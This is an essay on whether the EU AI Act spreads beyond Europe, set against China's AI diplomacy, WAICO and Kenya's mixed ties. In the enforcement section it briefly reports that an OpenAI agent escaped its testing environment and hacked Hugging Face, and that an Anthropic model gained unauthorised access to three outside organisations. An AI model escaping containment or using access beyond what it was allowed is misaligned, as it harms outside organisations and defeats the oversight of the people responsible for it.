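In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it can use it to show, with less paperwork, that they meet the Act's requirements. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025), but it still has to obey the Act.

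The safety chapter could benefit people in third countries even if no developer decides to extend it to them. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities will usually do so once, before releasing it anywhere, and any fix it makes to the model goes to every customer. According to the 2022 forecast, companies would avoid duplicating this kind of early, shared work.

A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission. They include the offices of the advertising agency McCann in Belgrade, Podgorica, Sarajevo, Skopje and Tirana. These offices operate in third countries that hope to join the EU, though they may have European clients. Few other signatories are from outside the EU and the United States. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, signed both parts of the code, but Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and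 Tencent signed neither.

A missing signature doesn't prove that a company is breaking the law, because both codes are voluntary. A better test is the public summary of training data, which the Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for these summaries in August 2026, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, though all of them had recently released models. Open-source models are not exempt, but providers of some older models have until 2027 to comply.

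MiniMax's summary is partial compliance with EU law, but it does not show how the company behaves in third countries. There is no good evidence that any big Chinese developer gives users in Africa or South-East Asia protections designed for Europeans. The AI Act therefore has few ways to take de facto effect where governments and companies build on Chinese models.

A European rule can spread worldwide and still do very little. American developers published summaries of their training data, and a Kenyan author can read them online as easily as a French one. But AIAL graded most of them around C for transparency and lower for usefulness. No developer listed the websites it had collected text from, so an author in either country still can't tell whether a company used her work. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

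### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has postponed the rules that would best test Bradford's argument, the Act's main high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The package became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties would have started to apply.

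| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | No change for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
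| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two new bans, covering sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It gave companies more room to process personal data when they look for bias, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. So the EU postponed much of the law but kept it, and made it stricter in places.

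It is too early to tell whether companies will apply the AI Act's high-risk rules outside Europe. Some vendors of hiring tools may prepare early, and a few may sell the compliant version everywhere. But the duties have been delayed and companies don't have to make that choice yet, so the lack of evidence today shouldn't count heavily against Bradford's argument.

### Enforcement and American pressure

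The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models. It soon demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

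Formal investigations could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the plans in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission may lack a legal basis, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Constantin (2026) described this dispute in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

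The outcome matters for third countries because a developer is unlikely to run a secure testing environment for Europe and a weaker one for everyone else. If the Commission can force OpenAI to contain its agents better, a hospital in Nairobi gains as much protection from an escaped agent as one in Paris. If the research exemption applies, the Act won't cover some of the most dangerous things developers do, wherever the victims are.

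The United States has tried to discourage companies from cooperating with the EU. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission confirmed the general-purpose code in August 2025, the American government accused it of forcing US companies to sign. Bradford's worry that a company could be punished at home for applying European rules everywhere is therefore reasonable. So far, though, most large American developers have signed, and Meta, the main holdout in 2025, joined the code on marking content a year later.

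It is harder to say whether American pressure produced the Omnibus. The timing fits, but Europeans had their own worries about competitiveness and would probably have wanted some delay even without American threats. The Commission has also continued its inquiries into two American companies, so pressure hasn't given the US government a veto.

### Whether the delay weakens or helps the template

The Omnibus arguably weakens the AI Act as a model for others. South Korea and Vietnam brought their AI laws into force before the EU's high-risk duties apply, so their officials can't yet learn from European inspections or court cases. A company building a product for several continents has the same problem. It would take a risk by spending heavily on worldwide compliance with a standard that the EU has already postponed once, particularly while its rivals wait.

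On a more hopeful reading, a lighter law is easier to adopt. If compliance costs less per job applicant, a vendor saves less by making a stripped-down version for Kenya. Governments with few inspectors might also find a simpler law easier to manage. Because the Act mostly prescribes procedures, as Crum observes, other countries can adopt those procedures and set their own standards. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, says that the amended Act keeps its risk-based approach, so the part that Vietnam and others borrowed remains.

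The first reading fits the facts better for high-risk systems. The Omnibus mostly gives companies more time, and a large vendor of hiring software will face largely the same duties in 2027 that it would have faced in 2026. The delay does little to reduce the cost of meeting those duties in Kenya, but it removes the immediate reason to build them into the product. General-purpose models are different because the EU kept their rules on schedule and strengthened the office that enforces them. If the Commission uses its enforcement powers, developers may find it simpler to make one compliant model for the world, at least where the change costs as little as adding a watermark.

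## What partnerships, infrastructure and AI models change

Every government that wants to use AI needs networks, computing power and models, whether or not it passes an AI law. Europe and China both offer help with these, and if the help comes with rules attached, a country could adopt one side's approach without its parliament voting on it.

### What Europe pays for

The EU's main offer to poorer countries is Global Gateway, an investment programme it launched in December 2021 as an alternative to China's Belt and Road. It covers energy, transport, health and education as well as digital projects. It originally aimed to mobilise up to €300 billion by 2027. In October 2025 the European Commission announced that the total had already passed €306 billion (*Team Europe reaches €300 billion target for Global Gateway investments*, 2025). The target is now €400 billion, according to the Council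 of the European Union's *Global Gateway*.

The €306 billion "mobilised" has not necessarily been spent. The total combines money from the EU, its member governments and their development banks, and it is hard to check. In the European Parliament's *Report on Global Gateway* (2026), two committees complained that the Commission had not explained how it reached the figure, and that the public could learn little about individual projects. EU auditors had already criticised the aid instrument that supplies much of the funding because its programmes lacked common indicators of progress, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*.

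Only a small part of Europe's development money seems to go to digital projects. ECDPM's *The European toolbox on international digital connectivity* puts European development financiers' digital investments at a little over €3.5 billion in 2024, around 10% of their portfolios. Bilal, Teevan and Tilmes conclude in *Financing inclusive digital transformation under the EU Global Gateway* that the EU has struggled to raise sizeable sums for this purpose.

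The larger projects are mostly cables and computing. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), a Commission progress report circulated by the Council of the European Union, lists an 11,700 km submarine cable from Italy to India with landings in East Africa, and support for 90,000 km of optical fibre in Nigeria. Another project links seven supercomputing centres in the EU with seven in Latin America and the Caribbean, partly so that researchers there can run AI applications. Serbia, North Macedonia and Moldova will host "AI Factory Antennas", which connect local researchers and companies to AI supercomputers in the EU.

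Global Gateway's regulatory aims are vague. Bilal and colleagues describe support for partner countries' regulatory frameworks as one of them, and the Parliament's committees want investments to come with stronger courts, anti-corruption measures and an "enabling regulatory environment". A government could satisfy all of that without an AI law. The progress report mentions no country that had to copy the AI Act to get a cable. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU might demand laws similar to its own in exchange for access to trade, but its digital investments show little sign of an equivalent bargain. Countries that hope to join the EU are an exception, since they must eventually adopt all EU law.

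Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada can pay for their own networks, so their digital partnerships with the EU consist mainly of regular ministerial meetings and joint research. The EU is working with Japan on 6G and submarine cable security, and with South Korea on quantum technology. The partnerships also cover AI governance, but Japan, South Korea and Canada have taken their own approaches to legislation. The talks might still make it easier for companies to satisfy several regulators at once, though that wouldn't spread the AI Act.

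### What China offers

China's counterpart is the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road. The name loosely covers the cables, mobile networks, data centres and surveillance cameras that Chinese companies sell abroad, often with loans from Chinese state banks. China publishes no audited total for it, so nobody can say with confidence which side spends more. Even an audited total would be hard to compare, because a sale by Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, may be state policy, ordinary business or both.

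Some partnerships include training. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos who study industrial automation and the Chinese perspective on AI at a vocational institute in eastern China. The United States sponsors a training centre in Burkina Faso built around American technology. Such courses may shape what officials and engineers consider normal, but any effect on law would be slow and very hard to trace.

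Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open weights, so a ministry can use one without paying a licence fee. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026).

China's diplomacy on AI began in earnest with the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which stressed national sovereignty and called for AI to be a public good under the United Nations. A plan on training and capacity-building followed in 2024, and a 13-point Action Plan on global governance in July 2025. Mok notes that the Action Plan doesn't mention China's competitive ambitions, while Washington's plan of the same week was openly about winning. The Action Plan also proposes that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, take a leading role in AI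 standards. Mok objects that this would shift decisions towards governments and away from the researchers, companies and civil society groups that now take part, an objection that would apply even if the standards were technically sensible.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's AI diplomacy now has a permanent institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Of the 37 members, 13 are in Africa and seven are in South-East Asia. India, Nigeria, Egypt and the EU's four digital partners had not joined. Xi called the organisation an answer to "the call of the Global South" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first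 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

WAICO was still not fully operating in November. Its agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

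Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, providing training, supporting open-source development, and working to "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A Council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could carry a decision. Members pay according to the Universal Postal Union's scale, and the Council can also accept money from companies and individuals.

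Magliveras worries that with only three ratifications a single vote could carry a decision. That would happen only if another member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds, but he is right that an organisation of three would be little more than a Chinese project. He also suggests that WAICO might one day produce binding principles, but nothing in the functions he lists obliges a member to change its law, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The Indian think tank CLAWS judges WAICO's immediate powers modest but calls it China's most serious attempt so far to write technology rules itself (*What is WAICO?*, 2026). At present, the claim that its powers are modest is easier to support.

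Membership is also a poor sign of allegiance, because many members have digital ties with the EU as well.

| WAICO member | Signed | Recent digital ties with the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 16 July 2026 | Negotiating a digital partnership |
| Kenya | 16 July 2026 | Digital dialogue covering AI and data governance |
| Serbia | 16 July 2026 | Chosen to host an AI Factory Antenna |
| Indonesia | 16 July 2026 | Technology investment event in Jakarta |
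| Vietnam | 31 July 2026 | Global Gateway business forum in Hanoi |
| Tanzania | 31 July 2026 | EU digital coordination hub |

Vietnam had its chargé d'affaires in Beijing sign, while Togo and Brunei sent ministers on the same day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This may only reflect a vacancy at the embassy. Joining requires little of a government and may bring training or cheaper technology, so refusing would probably have been a mistake for most of these countries.

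### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese models are popular in many third countries, but the available measurements are rough. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese chatbot, was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft estimates AI use from data its own products collect, adjusted for the devices and internet access people have in each country. That method is weak where few people own a Windows computer, and it would miss a ministry running a Chinese model on its own servers.

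Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face counted downloads instead. Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. But a download may be an automated test or a student's experiment, and the figure doesn't show how many users are in third countries. Both counts are also old for a fast-moving field. They support the claim that Chinese models have a real following outside China, particularly in Africa, but little more, since African users may prefer DeepSeek because of its price.

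### Whether equipment brings rules with it

The main argument that Chinese infrastructure spreads Chinese standards and practices comes from a 2021 article by the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz on what they called the Beijing effect. They argued that many governments want digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data and networks inside their borders, and that Chinese companies sell them the equipment to get it. Some Chinese standards and practices come with that equipment. Erie and Streinz also warned that a country might escape dependence on American companies only to become dependent on Chinese ones.

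Suppose a government wants to keep its citizens' records in the country but has no suitable data centre. A Chinese contractor offers to build one, with a loan from a Chinese bank. The contractor picks the hardware, trains the operators and gets the maintenance contract, and anything the government buys later has to work with the existing system. Once the records are in one state-run building, a law requiring local storage becomes easier to enforce and officials may find it easier to look at the records, without China having to ask for either change.

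Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would carry China's domestic rules abroad, but Erie and Streinz's argument depends only on the equipment being exported. Spiniello (2026) likewise argues in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that procurement, technical standards and switching costs help determine which rules take effect abroad.

Huawei supplied Belgrade with cameras capable of facial recognition, and Serbia's interior ministry then drafted laws, in 2021 and again in 2022, that would have allowed the police to use such technology on the public. Consistent with the Beijing effect, the cameras gave officials a reason to want a more permissive law, but the ministry withdrew both drafts after protests. Serbia also had a data protection law modelled on the GDPR, and its government had reason to care about the EU's reaction because it hoped to join. In a country without active campaigners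 or a reason to satisfy the EU, such a law might well have passed.

The argument is much more convincing for technical standards than for law. A camera network limits which software a city can add later, but it doesn't affect whether the police need a judge's permission to search the footage. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, two neighbours of China with strong state control, still used largely European terms in their AI statutes.

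Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, extend the worry to AI models, arguing that the spread of cheap open-weight models, together with China's diplomacy, could entrench Chinese standards and raise costs for American companies. They have good evidence that China's own standards are political. For instance, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank grades models on "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and historical issues. But they only infer that other countries will adopt such standards. The inference would be much stronger if a foreign government had made the benchmark a condition for buying a model, or had asked developers to register as China does. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that the outcome is still open and that China's engagement may be more performance than substance. They are writing to persuade Washington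 to take part in international talks, so they have reason to emphasise the danger.

However, China's censorship rules do have a de facto effect abroad, because developers train a model under them and then release the same weights to everyone. In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. A student in Nairobi who asks such a model about Taiwan may therefore get an answer shaped by Chinese law, just as the same student gets a watermark from Claude because of European law.

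The effect is narrow. Anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model to answer differently, and some developers have done so. China's requirements to register a service or submit to a security assessment don't apply abroad, because they cover companies serving the public in China. A slanted answer about Taiwan harms the student but doesn't give the Kenyan government any new power.

### Kenya, where both are active

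Kenya has taken much from both sides. Huawei built the national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi, under a 2019 Chinese-financed deal worth about 17.5 billion shillings (roughly $170 million). Huawei has also supplied fibre networks and police cameras. Kenya was among the first signatories of WAICO.

The EU and Kenya opened a digital dialogue that covers secure infrastructure, AI, data governance and public digital systems such as electronic identity. The EU also runs a coordination hub for its digital work in Kenya, and invited Kenyan officials to a meeting in Brussels in May 2026 to look for joint AI investments. These efforts are mostly talks and introductions to European companies, which may impress a Kenyan minister less than a finished data centre.

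Kenya's rules, however, look more European than Chinese. In November 2019, the same year as the Konza deal, Kenya passed a data protection act modelled on the GDPR. Its ministry for the digital economy issued a national AI strategy in March 2025, with support from Germany's development agency. The strategy is not a law, and the ministry had its own priorities, such as local data and jobs. But if Chinese infrastructure led countries to adopt Chinese-style law, Kenya is one of the places where the effect should be visible by now.

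Europe has had more influence on what Kenyan law requires, and China on the equipment that officials use. Kenya's GDPR-style act doesn't show that Europe controls what happens inside the data centre. A regulator with few inspectors may find it hard to check what a foreign contractor's engineers can see, and the act can't make the government replace equipment it is still paying for. It would become clearer whose influence is stronger if Kenya adopted strict logging and oversight rules that its Chinese systems could not meet, because the government would then have to pay for new systems or exempt itself from its own law.

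### The African Union's position and Europe's problem

The African Union (AU) has tried to give its 55 member states a common position. Its 2024 Continental AI Strategy focuses on development and on African data and languages. Spiniello reads it together with the AU's convention on cyber security and personal data and its framework for data policy. She agrees with the complaint that Bradford's account of three empires treats other countries as mere recipients, but she does not go as far as calling the AU a fourth empire. She considers the strategy valuable because it lets governments agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages.

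That role is modest but plausible. The strategy binds no member, and the AU has no single market to which it could restrict access and no data centres to sell. The EU and China also deal with African governments individually. Thirteen African governments had joined WAICO by August 2026, and the Commission invited five to its AI meeting in May, including four WAICO members. A common position would help most if African governments used it when buying technology, for example by all demanding the right to move their data to another supplier. Togo has little chance of getting that term from Huawei or Microsoft on its own.

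According to Mok, Europe has a different weakness, which is that the Brussels effect is passive. That was good enough for social media and online shopping, where a few American companies served most of the world. In AI, he argues, many governments want a domestic industry and models trained on their own languages, while the United States and China compete with subsidies and export controls. Europe finds it hard to match them because its members don't share a single industrial policy. He therefore wants a deliberate "Brussels Agenda", in which the EU would defend its values, work on international standards as well as its own regulations, and protect the role of companies and civil society in setting them.

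Kenya's experience supports his diagnosis. Market pull can't explain why a ministry in Nairobi accepted German help with its AI strategy. European influence there depended on people who went and offered help. His remedy is less convincing because it consists mostly of rules and meetings. A Kenyan health ministry that needs a cheap model fluent in Swahili gains little from a better-run standards body, and it can download a Chinese model today.

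The EU has begun to act on similar reasoning. Its International Digital Strategy of June 2025 includes a "Tech Business Offer" that promotes European companies abroad. A progress report a year later listed more than 300 participants at an event in Jakarta and more than 70 partnerships between European and Latin American or Caribbean businesses. The report did not include the number of governments that had bought a European AI system as a result.
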